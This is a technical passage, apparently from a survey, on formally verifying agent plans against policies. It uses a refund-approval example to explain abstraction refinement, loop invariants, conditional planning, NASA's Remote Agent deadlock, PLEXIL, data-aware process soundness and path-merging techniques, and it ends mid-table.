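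### Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement

The false alarm from the product search is still unsolved. A verifier could avoid it by tracking every fact about every order, but that brings back the billions of states. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, let false alarms determine which facts the model needs. The method starts with a coarse over-approximation that puts many real states into one group. One group has a move to another if at least one of its members does. The verifier then repeats three steps:

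1. Check the coarse model. If it obeys the policy, so does the real plan, and the verifier stops.
2. If there is a counterexample, follow it through the real plan, keeping the set of real states that could have come this far. If the set is never empty, the violation is real and the verifier reports it.
3. If the set becomes empty, the alarm is false. Split the group where the real states got stuck, and start again.

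For the refund plan, the coarse model can be the 27-pair product that ignores the guards. Its counterexample is path 8, which the verifier follows with real amounts:

| Step on path 8 | Amounts that could have come this far |
|---|---|
| after `get_order` | all |
| first guard, "no" branch | 0 to 500 |
| second guard, "no" branch | 0 to 500 |
| third guard, "yes" branch | none |

The real states stop at the third guard. The group there, "at the third guard, not asked", contains reachable states with amounts up to 500, which can't continue to `refund_large`, and states with larger amounts, which could continue but which the plan never reaches. To separate them, the verifier adds the fact "amount above 500" to the model.

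This doubles the bound from 27 to 54, but the second search reaches fewer states, 14 instead of 16, because the guards now rule out some combinations. None of the 14 states contains "error", so the plan is safe. The verifier needed one fact about the amount and none about damage. If the plan read the order again, step 2 would find amounts that fit the whole path and report a real violation.

The system by Clarke and colleagues would prove the original plan on its first attempt, because it takes its initial facts from the conditions in the program. The idea of starting with unconstrained variables comes from Robert Kurshan's earlier localization reduction, which can only restore whole variables. It would therefore bring back all 4.3 billion amounts where one yes-or-no fact is enough.

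Choosing the split that creates the fewest groups is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm is known for the general case. The difficulty comes from states that are neither reachable nor able to continue along the counterexample, since they could go on either side of the split. Clarke and colleagues put them with the unreachable states that could continue, which is quick but may create more groups than necessary. The process must end if there are finitely many states, because the verifier can't split a group with only one member.

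The method works only for requirements about all paths. An over-approximation can't prove, for example, that a large refund is possible, because the path that shows it might exist only in the approximation.

The largest test was a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 one-bit memory cells, and so up to 2⁵⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰) possible states. Two other model checkers failed on it. The new system simplified 144 variables, refined the model three times and found a previously unnoticed error. This was only one design, however, and Fujitsu's engineers had already simplified it by hand from about 61,500 lines of code to 10,600. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003) point out in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* that such simplification usually took considerable creativity, and automating it was the purpose of their method.

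### Plans with loops

Symbolic execution may never finish on a loop, so verifiers also treat loops in other ways. Suppose that every order in a certain queue is large, and that the agent can ask for approval only while a manager is online:

```
asked = false
tries = 0
while not asked and tries < 10:
    if manager_online():
        request_approval(order)
        asked = true
    tries = tries + 1
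refund_large(order)
```

This plan is unsafe. If the manager is offline ten times in a row, the agent leaves the loop and pays anyway.

A verifier can unroll the loop by replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its body. With five copies and no check for longer runs, the verifier would accept this plan, because every run that leaves the loop within five iterations has requested approval. With ten copies, it finds the violation. Unrolling is good at finding real errors, but it proves a plan safe only if the verifier also shows that no run needs more iterations than there are copies.

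If the author removes the limit on tries, so that the loop reads `while not asked`, the plan becomes safe. But the manager could stay offline for any number of passes, so no fixed number of copies covers every run.

Another option is to ignore the loop's condition and let the agent skip the loop entirely, or repeat or leave after any iteration. The product search then needs only one copy of the loop body to cover any number of iterations. This over-approximates the plan's behavior, so if the search finds no violation of a safety property, the property is proved. The method works well when the policy doesn't depend on why the loop ended, as when the refund plan repeats `get_order` until the database answers. For the approval loop it causes a false alarm, because the model includes runs in which the agent leaves before asking for approval. It also can't prove that a loop ends, because the model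 allows the agent to repeat forever.

The remaining approach is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and stays true after every pass. In Hoare's notation, with I for the invariant and B for the loop's condition, the rule is:

From {I ∧ B} S {I}, conclude {I} while B do S {I ∧ ¬B}.

For the repaired loop, let I be "if `asked` is true, the agent has called `request_approval`". Before the loop, `asked` is false, so I holds. A pass with the manager offline changes nothing, and a pass with the manager online makes the call before setting `asked` to true, so I still holds after either. When the loop ends, `asked` is true, so by I the agent has requested approval. The proof covers any number of passes but, as usual with Hoare's rules, doesn't show that the loop ever ends.

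Somebody still has to find the invariant, and if the proof fails, either the plan or the invariant may be wrong. Here a model checker could find the invariant automatically. If the model includes the value of `asked`, a search of the product reaches only two combinations at the top of the loop: `asked` false with policy state "not asked", and `asked` true with policy state "asked". The set of reachable states is an invariant, and in this case it is strong enough for the proof.

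## 1998–2022: Conditional plans in space missions, software agents and business processes

A verifier can show that the approval loop might never end, but it does not produce a better plan. From 1998, Alessandro Cimatti, Marco Pistore, Marco Roveri and Paolo Traverso used model checking to generate plans as well as verify them. Their planner constructs conditional plans that reach the goal whatever the outcomes of the agent's actions.

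### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

*Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking* (Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso, 1998) deals with actions with several possible outcomes, when nobody knows at planning time which will occur. Most tool calls are like this. Suppose a shop owes a customer a refund, and the case is always in one of three states: "owed", "locked" or "refunded".

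| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| owed | `pay_card` | refunded, or locked if the card has expired |
| owed | `pay_bank` | refunded, or still owed if the transfer bounces |
| locked | `pay_cash` | refunded |

The planner works backwards from the goal and collects the states from which it can guarantee success:

1. Start with "refunded".
2. Add every state that has an action whose outcomes are all in the collection, and write down that action. "Locked" joins because of `pay_cash`. "Owed" can't join yet, since a card payment may lead to "locked" and a transfer may leave the case at "owed", and neither state was in the collection when this round began.
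3. Repeat. "Owed" now joins, because both outcomes of `pay_card` are in the collection.

The resulting plan is to pay by card and, if the card has expired, to pay in cash. The planner added the "if" step itself. Its rule resembles the one Clarke and Emerson's algorithm uses for AF, except that the planner may choose the action. It needs only one action whose outcomes are all good. For large problems the planner stores the collection as a decision diagram. If a round adds nothing to the collection and the start state is still missing, no such plan exists.

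That happens here if the shop keeps no cash. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish three guarantees that a plan can give, and *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (1999) had already expressed them in temporal logic:

| Kind of plan | Guarantee | Formula | Plan for a shop without cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | at least one run reaches the goal | EF(refunded) | pay by card and hope |
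| Strong | every run reaches the goal | AF(refunded) | none |
| Strong cyclic | the goal stays possible throughout every run | AG EF(refunded) | repeat the bank transfer until it succeeds |

*The Planning Spectrum* (2011) calls strong cyclic plans a compromise between weak and strong plans. Its example is a robot that may drop whatever it picks up. No strong plan exists for this robot, but "try again until it works" is a sensible strategy.

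To find a strong cyclic plan, the algorithm in *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) first looks for strong steps. If there are none, it accepts actions that have at least one outcome in the collection, as long as their other outcomes stay within the states it has covered. `pay_bank` qualifies because a bounced transfer only leads back to "owed", but `pay_card` doesn't because it can lead to "locked", which has no way out without cash.

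The model still contains a run in which every transfer bounces. A strong cyclic plan is therefore guaranteed to reach its goal only under a fairness assumption, which means that if the agent keeps repeating an action in the same state, each possible outcome eventually occurs. This is reasonable for faults that come and go. If half of all transfers bounce at random, the chance of ten failures in a row is 1 in 1,024. Fairness is a bad assumption when failure depends on runtime data that stays the same between attempts. If the customer gave a wrong account number, for example, every transfer will bounce. The three-state model represents both cases the same way.

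None of this enforces a policy yet. The planner could enforce one by searching the product of its actions and a policy automaton, and refusing any action that might lead to the error state.

### The Remote Agent

Even a strong plan can fail if the program that carries it out is faulty. In May 1999, NASA let an AI system called the Remote Agent control the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for a short experiment. The system had a planner, an Executive that carried out the plans, and a component that diagnosed faults. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they checked parts of the Executive with the model checker SPIN.

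The first check took place in 1997, while NASA was still developing the system. The Executive runs many tasks at once, and two tasks may require opposite settings, such as the same camera being on and off. Each task therefore locks the properties it needs in a table. A background process compares this table with the spacecraft's actual condition and interrupts any task whose property has failed. The team modelled only the operations on this table, reducing about 3,000 lines of LISP code to a 500-line model with a few tasks and properties. They checked that a task releases all its locks before it ends, and that if a locked property fails, every task relying on it stops.

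SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and never took more than 20 seconds. The check revealed five errors in the LISP code. One broke the first requirement, three broke the second, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The developers thought testing would probably have missed them. But building the model by hand took the team about 12 person-weeks.

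The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on Monday 17 May 1999. By 7 o'clock the next morning it had achieved 70% of its objectives, and the Executive was stuck. Two of its tasks had each ended up waiting for a signal from the other:

1. The first task checked whether a new signal had arrived. None had, so it decided to sleep until one did.
2. Before it fell asleep, the second task sent the signal.
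3. The first task went to sleep anyway and waited for a signal that it had already missed.
4. The second task waited for a reply, which only the first task could send.

The guard "no new signal" was true when the task tested it and false when the task acted on it. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not produced this timing. The ground team found the cause the same afternoon, and on Friday the Remote Agent completed the remaining objectives. The refund plan has a similar weakness if someone can change an order's amount between the third guard and the payment.

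One of the five errors found in 1997 had exactly the same form as the in-flight error, but was in a different part of the Executive. The 1997 check didn't cover the code that failed in flight, because programmers wrote that code after the check had ended. The check was meant to evaluate the method, and there weren't enough staff for a complete verification. After the flight, Havelund and colleagues tried to find the error without being told where it was. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and over a weekend a second group modelled them and found the deadlock. Members of both groups had noticed the resemblance to the 1997 error before they ran the model checker, which makes the result less impressive. However, the check had come to require little work. With attention on one small piece of code, the abstraction took about two hours.

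Even for the parts it modeled, the team simplified the code informally, without proving that the model contained every possible run, and they acknowledge that they may have lost errors in doing so. All the errors they found were real, but finding none would have been weak evidence that the code was correct. A perfect check of the plan would not have prevented the deadlock either, because the fault was in the program that executed the plan.

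### PLEXIL: conditions with an exact meaning

A verifier's result applies to the real agent only if the executor runs the plan as the verifier assumes. *Universal-Executive and PLEXIL* (Verma, Iatauro and colleagues, 2006) presents the Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL), which NASA built with this in mind. The language is small and predictable enough for formal analysis, and its executor can run plans on spacecraft, robots and instruments.

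A PLEXIL plan consists of nodes with conditions attached. A start condition determines when a node may begin, a repeat condition determines whether it runs again, and a precondition makes the node fail if it doesn't hold at the start. In the refund plan, `refund_large` could have the start condition "amount above 500" and the precondition "`asked` is true". For a large order without an approval request, the node would then fail and no payment would be made. Conditions in PLEXIL can also be "unknown", for example before a sensor has delivered a reading, so a verifier that checks only "true" and "false" for each guard could miss a possible run.

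Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu (2007), in *A Formal Analysis Framework for PLEXIL*, describe mathematically how such plans execute, in order to study whether execution is deterministic and whether it terminates. The description consists of five relations, the first of which defines how a single node changes state (PLEXIL Group, *PLEXIL Semantics*). The definition of a safe plan in the first section assumes determinism, because it uses run(P, d) to mean the single run of plan P on data d. If two nodes could start in either order, the same data might lead to several runs, and all of them would have to obey the policy.

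Researchers later analysed PLEXIL with symbolic execution and found two errors in the language's definition. One could crash the executor. The other, in the if-then-else construct, could cause a deadlock, so even a correctly written plan with an "if" step might get stuck.

### Agents that act on beliefs

Some agent programs are sets of rules instead of single plans. In the language AgentSpeak, each rule has the form "if this happens while you believe that, do the following". The agent updates its beliefs from what it perceives and picks a rule that applies. Each rule is in effect a small conditional plan whose guard refers to a belief.

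No one can predict what an agent will perceive, so the usual approach is to treat perceptions as free inputs. Whenever the agent looks at the world, the model checker explores every combination of things the agent might perceive. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) applies model checking to the decision-making component alone, because methods that model the decisions and the physical system together scale poorly as the decisions become more complex. For the refund plan, the perceptions are "the amount is above 500" and "the order is damaged", which gives four combinations, and each further look multiplies that number.

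The model checker proves that if the agent believes an order is large, it requests approval before paying. This statement is about the agent's beliefs, so it is still true if `get_order` wrongly returns 80 for an order of 800 and the agent pays without approval. Free inputs can also produce false alarms, since the search includes impossible combinations such as a parcel that is both delivered and lost in transit. The designer can exclude these, but each exclusion is an assumption about the world that may be wrong.

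Model checking can be very slow even for small agent programs. *State-space reduction* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2004) therefore introduced property-based slicing for AgentSpeak, which removes the parts of a program that cannot affect the property being checked. The refund policy doesn't depend on damage, so the verifier can delete the second guard and `log_damage`. This leaves seven positions and two yes-or-no facts, so the bound on the number of states falls from 72 to 7 × 2 × 2 = 28.

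The deletion is valid only because `log_damage` changes neither the amount nor `asked`. It would be wrong for the property "every order ends in a refund", because the agent could wait forever for `log_damage` to return. Bordini and colleagues tried their algorithm on a program for a Mars rover and reported a significant reduction in the number of states. Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher also report a significant improvement from slicing in *Slicing Agent Programs for More Efficient Verification* (2019). The saving depends on the property, and slicing can remove little when a policy mentions every tool.

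### Business processes with data

Companies have long described their routines as workflows, which are graphs of activities with choices between them. Language-model agents have more recently used similar graphs. Software often extracts a company's workflow from records of past cases, and people then edit it by hand, so there may be combinations of data that nobody has considered.

The standard correctness requirement is soundness. De Leoni, Felli and Montali (2018), in *A Holistic Approach for Soundness Verification of Decision-Aware Process Models*, extended it to processes whose choices depend on data. Such a process is sound if:

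1. from every situation it can reach, it can still finish;
2. when it finishes, no parallel activity is left running;
3. some data leads to each of its activities.

The refund plan and the faulty version without the call to `request_approval` are both sound, so a soundness check doesn't replace a policy check. The first condition of soundness has the form AG EF(finished), like the guarantee of a strong cyclic plan. It requires only that some future data would allow the process to finish, so the loop that waits for a manager passes even if no manager ever comes online.

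In *Soundness of Data-Aware Processes with Arithmetic Conditions*, Felli, Montali and Winkler (2022) model how the Italian police handle road fines. One activity in the model sends an appeal to the prefecture and records a dismissal code. If the code is greater than 1, no later activity can take place and the case is stuck, because the model lacked a condition on the value that the activity may write.

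Their method is easiest to see in a simpler example, an auction. A timer starts at a positive number and the offer starts at 0. While the timer is above 0, it can count down or someone can make a higher bid. Once it has expired, the auctioneer can sell the item if the offer is above 0. Symbolic execution would follow one bid, two bids, three bids and so on forever. Felli and colleagues instead pair each position in the process with a formula about the *current* values. After the first bid the formula is

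timer > 0 ∧ offer > 0.

For the second bid, let o′ be the old offer and o the new one. The verifier records only that some o′ exists with o′ > 0 and o > o′. If offers can be fractions, this is equivalent to o > 0, so the formula is the same as before and the verifier needn't follow any more bids. The resulting graph is finite, and for each node a solver checks whether some values there make the end unreachable. It finds such values when the timer expires without a bid. Bidding is over and there is no offer to accept, so the auction can never finish.

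With whole numbers the formulas would be offer ≥ 1, offer ≥ 2, offer ≥ 3 and so on, and the graph would never close. In general no verifier can avoid this kind of problem. Felli, Montali and Winkler (2022), in *Linear-Time Verification of Data-Aware Dynamic Systems with Arithmetic*, point out that a process with arithmetic can imitate a two-counter machine, a program that adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from two whole numbers and tests whether they are 0. Such machines can carry out any computation, so by Turing's result the question whether they ever reach a given step is undecidable. The paper shows that any one of four restrictions makes the question decidable:

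| Restriction | What the process may do |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity constraints | compare variables with each other and with constants, if the values can be fractions |
| Gap-order constraints | require one whole number to exceed another by at least some fixed amount |
| Feedback freedom | use addition and subtraction, but let a variable's later value depend on its earlier one only through another variable that stays unchanged in between |
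| Bounded lookback | use addition and subtraction, if the current values depend on a limited number of earlier steps |

Gap-order constraints solve the whole-number auction problem. The verifier can treat "at least 1" and "at least 2" as the same condition because the process compares the offer only with 0.

For agent plans, the most useful result is that every process without loops has bounded lookback. The refund plan has no loops, so it qualifies, and it would still qualify if it added postage to the amount. This doesn't contradict King's example of undecidable guards, because those guards multiplied variables by each other, which these processes are not allowed to do. An agent that works through a queue and keeps a running total of its refunds meets none of the four restrictions, because the total depends on every earlier order. A verifier may still succeed on such a plan, but it isn't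 guaranteed to finish. Limiting the number of orders per run restores the guarantee, because the plan can then be written without a loop.

The guarantee also depends on the type of requirement. All four restrictions work for requirements that concern one run at a time, such as the refund policy, as long as the verifier can also express the requirement's negation. In *CTL\*, model checking for data-aware dynamic systems with arithmetic*, Felli, Montali and Winkler (2022) considered requirements that mix "all paths" and "some path". Checking these is decidable under monotonicity constraints but undecidable in general under feedback freedom and bounded lookback. Their undecidability proof uses a different formula from the one for soundness, and their soundness check still works whenever the graphs it needs are finite. *Linear-Time Verification of Data-Aware Processes Modulo Theories via Covers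 and Automata* (2023) extended the positive result for single runs under bounded lookback to processes that also look up values in a read-only database, which is closer to what an agent does when it calls `get_order`.

Felli and colleagues tested their soundness checker on all 12 suitable processes they could find in the literature, and each met one of the restrictions. Five were unsound. Four of these could get stuck, and one contained an activity that could not be reached with any data. The slowest check, of a hospital's billing process, took about three minutes and 229,467 calls to the solver. The checker took 2 minutes and 16 seconds on one version of the road fines process, compared with 1.9 hours for an earlier method. The sample was small, and three of the 12 were versions of the same process. Some models also took considerably longer to check when the researchers added more variables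 to their conditions.

The same group also checked rules that resemble the refund policy. They confirmed in 13 seconds that a bank's credit process opens a loan only after the applicant has passed both verification and the credit decision. They found that a hospital's model for treating sepsis was sound but didn't guarantee that triage comes before antibiotics, although the hospital had assumed it did.

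## 2001–2014: Merging paths through conditional code

The refund plan has eight paths, counting those that can never run, which is few enough to list in a table. Suppose the shop adds 17 conditional steps between the damage step and the last guard. Each tests one fact about the order and makes one call unrelated to approval, such as thanking a regular customer or notifying a supplier. The plan now has 20 conditional steps and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths, but only 43 positions. The first and last guards still test the same amount, so half of the paths are impossible and 524,288 remain.

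Searching the product of the plan and the policy automaton covers all these paths quickly. But if the search ignores the amount, it raises the same false alarm as before, and abstraction refinement has to search again. Another approach is to decide which facts the verifier should keep wherever two branches meet. After the damage step, the policy no longer depends on whether the agent logged any damage, so the verifier can drop that fact. The policy still depends on whether the agent requested approval, so the verifier must keep that fact, along with the amounts for which the agent requested it, which the proof also requires.

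### What to keep when branches meet

Das, Lerner and Seigle (2002), in *ESP*, compared three answers.

Full merging, the method used in ordinary data-flow analysis, takes the least computation. The verifier keeps a single summary for each position in the plan. After the first conditional step, the summary is "asked, amount above 500" on one branch and "not asked, amount at most 500" on the other. Merging them gives "asked or not asked, any amount". This allows for a large order without an approval request, so the verifier raises a false alarm at the last guard.

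The opposite approach keeps every path separate, as King's symbolic execution does. This proves the plan safe, but the verifier reaches the last guard with 524,288 analyses, nearly all of which differ only in facts the policy doesn't depend on.

Das and colleagues proposed a compromise, property simulation. Where two branches meet, the verifier merges their summaries only if the policy automaton is in the same state in both. On the long refund plan it works like this:

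1. The first guard splits the analysis in two. One branch calls `request_approval`, which moves the automaton to "asked". The branches meet in different policy states, so the verifier keeps both summaries.
2. The damage guard splits each summary in two, which makes four. `log_damage` doesn't move the automaton. Where the branches meet, the two "asked" summaries merge and so do the two "not asked" summaries, and the fact about damage drops out. Two summaries are left.
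3. The same happens at each of the 17 added steps.
4. At the last guard, "asked, amount above 500" can only continue to `refund_large` and "not asked, amount at most 500" can only continue to `refund_small`. The plan is safe.

| Method | What the verifier has just before the last guard | Summaries there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full merging | asked or not asked, any amount | 1 | false alarm |
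| Separate paths | the outcome of all 19 earlier guards | 524,288 | safe |
| Property simulation | "asked, amount above 500" and "not asked, amount at most 500" | 2 | safe |

The verifier never holds more than four summaries at once, however many unrelated steps the shop adds. The idea behind the rule is that a branch probably matters to the policy if its two sides leave the automaton in different states, and probably doesn't otherwise. Das and colleagues argue that this matches how careful programmers work, since someone who opens a file only under a certain condition will test that condition again before closing it.

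The version they built records only facts of the form "this variable equals this constant". It would learn nothing from the guard `order.amount > 500` and would raise the false alarm after all. The author could get around this by storing the comparison once, as `large = order.amount > 500`, and testing `large` both times. (The general method also allows richer facts, at a higher cost.) Within a single procedure, the running time of this version is at most proportional to

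V² × E × D,

where V is the number of variables, E the number of moves in the plan and D the number of policy states. For the plan with 20 conditional steps this comes to about 76,000, and for one with 40 steps to about 590,000. The number of possible paths rises meanwhile from 524,288 to about 550 billion.

Das and colleagues tested ESP on the GNU C compiler, gcc, which has 140,000 lines of code. Gcc opens up to 15 output files, each depending on a separate user setting, and later writes to them from 646 places. A verifier that keeps every path separate might have to carry all 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of open and unopened files through the whole compiler. ESP checked one file at a time, so it needed only two configurations, one where the file is open and its setting is on, and one where the file is not open and its setting is off. It proved that all 646 calls write to valid, open files,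 and took 73 seconds per file on average on a 2002 laptop. The test covered only one program and one policy, and it required some manual work. They modelled one function by hand and duplicated three others, because ESP merged too much where several callers entered the same function.

### When property simulation discards too much

Property simulation over-approximates the plan, so it never misses a violation but can cause false alarms. Consider a plan that chooses a route for the refund before it asks for approval:

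```
if order.amount > 500:
    route = "manual"
else:
    route = "automatic"
if order.amount > 500:
    request_approval(order)
if route == "manual":
    refund_large(order)
```

The plan is safe, because only large orders get the manual route and all large orders go through approval. But neither branch of the first conditional step changes the policy automaton's state, so the verifier merges the branches and loses the connection between the amount and the route. After the second step it has two summaries, but `route` could be "manual" in both, so it wrongly reports that a large refund could be made without approval.

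Swapping the first two steps solves the problem, because the approval step then separates the two policy states and the amount determines the route within each. Das and colleagues describe the harmful order as much rarer than the harmless ones, and in early trials on parts of a large commercial operating system they had found no case where it mattered. Plans written by language models may not follow the habits of careful programmers, however. If an alarm turns out to be false, the verifier can start abstraction refinement from the result to restore the missing fact.

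### Compact verification conditions

Some verifiers translate the plan into a logical formula, called a verification condition, instead of walking through the plan. If a theorem prover can prove the formula, the plan meets its requirement. The classic translation uses Edsger Dijkstra's weakest preconditions. It starts with the requirement at the end of the plan and works backwards, computing what must be true before each step. For plans without loops, this means nobody has to come up with the intermediate statements that Hoare's method needs.

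Let wp(S, Q) be the condition under which S runs without an error and ends with Q true. The rule for a conditional, which Paskevich (2026), in *Verification Conditions*, still gives in essentially this form, is

wp(if B then S else T, Q) = (B ⇒ wp(S, Q)) ∧ (¬B ⇒ wp(T, Q)).

Q appears once on the left and twice on the right. Q stands for everything that the rest of the plan requires, so each conditional step duplicates the formula for what follows it. In the long refund plan, 19 conditional steps precede the last one, and the requirement that `asked` be true before `refund_large` can appear 2¹⁹ = 524,288 times, once for each path through those 19 steps.

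In *Avoiding Exponential Explosion* (2001), Flanagan and Saxe prevented this copying by giving every intermediate value its own name. Let α be the amount and a₁ the value of `asked` after the first conditional step. That step becomes a statement about a₁:

(α > 500 ∧ a₁) ∨ (α ≤ 500 ∧ ¬a₁).

The rest of the formula can now refer to a₁ without repeating how it got its value. The verification condition for the original refund plan is, in essence,

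[(α > 500 ∧ a₁) ∨ (α ≤ 500 ∧ ¬a₁)] ⇒ (α > 500 ⇒ a₁),

which is true for every α and a₁. An unrelated step adds a part of its own and leaves the others alone.

Leino (2004), in *Efficient weakest preconditions*, explained why this works. Once every value has its own name, the plan contains no assignments, so running a step S changes nothing. If Q is true before S, it is true afterwards. The condition "S runs without an error and ends with Q true" therefore splits into two parts:

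- S runs without an error.
- Either S cannot reach its end, or Q is true.

Q now appears only once, outside S, even when S is a conditional with two branches. The split would be wrong if S contained assignments, since S might change a variable in Q.

The resulting formula is at most quadratic in the size of the program, and Flanagan and Saxe found it close to linear in practice. They built the method into the Extended Static Checker for Java, which could then check large procedures that had exceeded the available time and memory. Lourenço, Frade and Pinto later achieved linear size in *Formalizing Single-assignment Program Verification* and proved their translation sound and complete. Leino notes that his version of the formula may still grow exponentially if steps can fail and jump to an error handler. This could affect agent plans, since many tool calls can fail this way.

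A short formula can still be hard to prove. Leino points out that one could keep the original rule but give Q a name, so that each branch contains the name instead of a copy. The formula would be small, but a prover that handles the two branches separately would still work through Q twice for one conditional step and 524,288 times for 19. Flanagan and Saxe's formula avoids this repetition, but it still contains an "or" for each conditional step, and in the worst case a solver has to try the combinations.

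How hard the solver's task is depends on the policy. In the refund plan, the proof needs only the part about a₁, and a good solver can ignore the other 18 unrelated steps. Suppose instead that each of 20 conditional steps adds a different surcharge, and the policy forbids a total of exactly 1,000. Every step is now relevant, and the solver has to determine whether some selection of the surcharges adds up to 1,000. This is the subset-sum problem, which no known algorithm solves quickly for all lists of large numbers. Compact formulas remove the exponential growth that the translation introduced, but they do not remove the difficulty of the underlying problem.

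### Merging in symbolic execution

Symbolic execution can merge paths in a similar way without discarding anything. Kuznetsov, Kinder and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient State Merging in Symbolic Execution*, combine two states by writing each value that differs as an if-then-else expression. After the first conditional step of the refund plan, `asked` is true in one state and false in the other. The merged state allows any amount and contains

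asked = ite(α > 500, true, false),

where ite(c, p, q) means "p if c is true, otherwise q". At the call to `refund_large` the path condition includes α > 500, so the expression is true and the plan passes. Full merging discarded exactly this link between the amount and the approval.

Merging makes the solver's work harder. In separate states `asked` is a plain value that the verifier can look up, but in the merged state it is a formula, and every later test of it needs the solver. Kuznetsov and colleagues illustrate this with `echo`, a small program that prints its arguments. A variable records whether printing should start at argument 1 or 2. The loops use this variable repeatedly, so merging the two cases before the loops slows the whole analysis. But the inner loop also leaves behind a counter that the program never uses again, and merging states that differ only in this counter does not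 slow the analysis. With five arguments of up to ten characters, merging these states reduces the number of final states from 110,000 to two.

Their method therefore estimates how often later solver queries will involve each variable. It merges two states only if each frequently used variable either has the same value in both or already contains symbols. A bad estimate can waste time but can't change the verdict. In the long refund plan, no later guard uses `damaged`, and the policy check uses `asked` only once, so a verifier could reasonably merge after every step and reach the last guard with a single state.

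Kuznetsov and colleagues added this to KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, and ran both versions for an hour on each of the GNU Coreutils, a set of standard Unix commands. The new version explored up to 11 orders of magnitude more paths. These numbers are estimates, because an exact count of the paths in merged states would have required repeating the search without merging. The new version explored fewer paths than plain KLEE on 14 commands and crashed on five others. The researchers attribute the slower cases mainly to if-then-else expressions, because their estimate left out the extra work these create. The command `sleep` shows why merging usually helps anyway. It adds up a list of numbers, and merging turned the sum into a complicated expression that made several later questions harder, but there were far fewer states to ask them about.

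### Veritesting

Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting*, merged more aggressively. Their system follows individual paths until it reaches a guard that depends on the input. It then collects the code ahead that it can easily translate into formulas and summarises all paths through that code at once. It returns to following individual paths at system calls and other code that is hard to model.

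The Veritesting paper gives the example of a loop that reads 100 characters and counts how many are "B". The program fails if the count is exactly 75. Each character either is or isn't a "B", so there are 2¹⁰⁰ paths, and a path chosen at random has only about a one in four million chance of reaching the fault. Veritesting found the fault in 47 seconds, while four other tools, including the one by Kuznetsov and colleagues, failed to find it within an hour.

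The gains on real programs were smaller. Avgerinos and colleagues compared their system with and without veritesting on 1,023 Linux programs, for 30 minutes each:

| | Without veritesting | With veritesting |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 76 | 148 |
| Share of code covered | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Share of time spent in the solver | 19% | 63% |
| Analyses that timed out | 1.2% | 6.4% |

The ordinary method could explore every path in 46 programs, and veritesting finished those 73% faster. But veritesting's formulas were harder to solve, which worsened some results. Coverage improved for 446 programs and fell for 206, and veritesting missed 13 of the 76 bugs that the ordinary method had found. Among programs whose coverage changed by more than five percentage points, the solver took 30% of the running time where veritesting helped most and 73% where it did worst.

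Most of these experiments looked for bugs within a time limit, so they are weaker evidence about proofs. A bug-finding tool can skip a path on which the solver times out, but a verifier that has to cover every branch can't pass the plan until the solver returns a result. Agent plans are much smaller than Linux programs, which should help, but nearly every step calls an outside tool, and veritesting stops merging at such calls. To merge paths across a call to `log_damage`, a verifier needs a description of what the call does.

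### Summaries of procedures

Such descriptions also help when a plan uses the same code several times. Suppose the shop moves the approval request into a procedure, `get_approval`, which contains ten conditional steps to find the right manager, choose a language and so on. The procedure then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. If the plan calls it three times in a row and the verifier copies its body into each place, there are 1,024³, or about 1.07 billion, paths through the three copies.

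ESP analyses the body once for each policy state in which a call can begin and records the policy state in which it ends. If every path through `get_approval` calls `request_approval`, the summary has two lines:

| Policy state before `get_approval` | Policy state after it |
|---|---|
| not asked | asked |
| asked | asked |

On each later call from the same policy state, the verifier looks up the result. It analyses the body again only if the call adds new facts about the data.

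A summary saves this much only because it omits details of the procedure. Kuznetsov and colleagues note that an exact summary, one that describes every result of every path, takes about as much work to use as analysing the procedure again. Its if-then-else expressions still contain the branches. A shorter summary over-approximates the procedure, which can cause false alarms. One remedy, which they attribute to Ondrej Sery and colleagues, is to try the short summary first and insert the full body only if the check fails. This saves time only when the plan is safe.

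A person can also write the summary, as a contract. The contract states what must be true before a call and what the procedure then guarantees. The proof splits into two parts: the body fulfils the contract, and the rest of the plan is safe if it does. In the second part the verifier never looks at the body, so the 1,024 paths through `get_approval` count once instead of being multiplied at every call. (The 2026 system Soteria treats sub-plans this way.)

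It is hard to write a contract that guarantees enough. Suppose the contract for `log_damage` guarantees only that the damage report exists afterwards. Under that contract, the call could also change the order, so a careful verifier must assume that the amount may be different, and the proof of the refund plan fails at the last guard. The contract should also guarantee that `log_damage` changes neither the amount nor `asked`. The verifier usually can't inspect the body of an outside tool, so it may be impossible to prove that the tool meets its contract. If the contract is wrong, the verifier can pass an unsafe plan.

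### Removing what cannot matter

With the contracts in place, a verifier can also delete the 18 unrelated steps before it starts. Only the first and last guards remain, giving four possible paths, of which real data can produce only two. Bordini and colleagues applied this technique, called slicing, to AgentSpeak programs. ESP similarly drops, for each procedure, the variables whose values cannot reach a call named in the policy.

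The same idea works on formulas. *Small Formulas for Large Programs* (2010) describes a method that removes irrelevant conditions while the analysis is still building its formula. For example, merging two paths of the refund plan gives

(α > 500 ∧ β) ∨ (α > 500 ∧ ¬β),

where β means that the order is damaged. This is equivalent to α > 500, so damage disappears from the formula. The simplified formula is always equivalent to the original, so the method can't introduce a false alarm.

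Deleting a step from the plan is riskier. For example, a step that stops the plan when approval is missing makes no tool call and changes no data, but deleting it could make a safe plan look unsafe.

The techniques differ mainly in what they discard. Even with a technique marked "no" in the last column, a verifier can raise a false alarm if its solver stops without an answer and the verifier treats that as a violation.

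| Technique | What it discards | Can it cause false alarms? |
|---|---|---|
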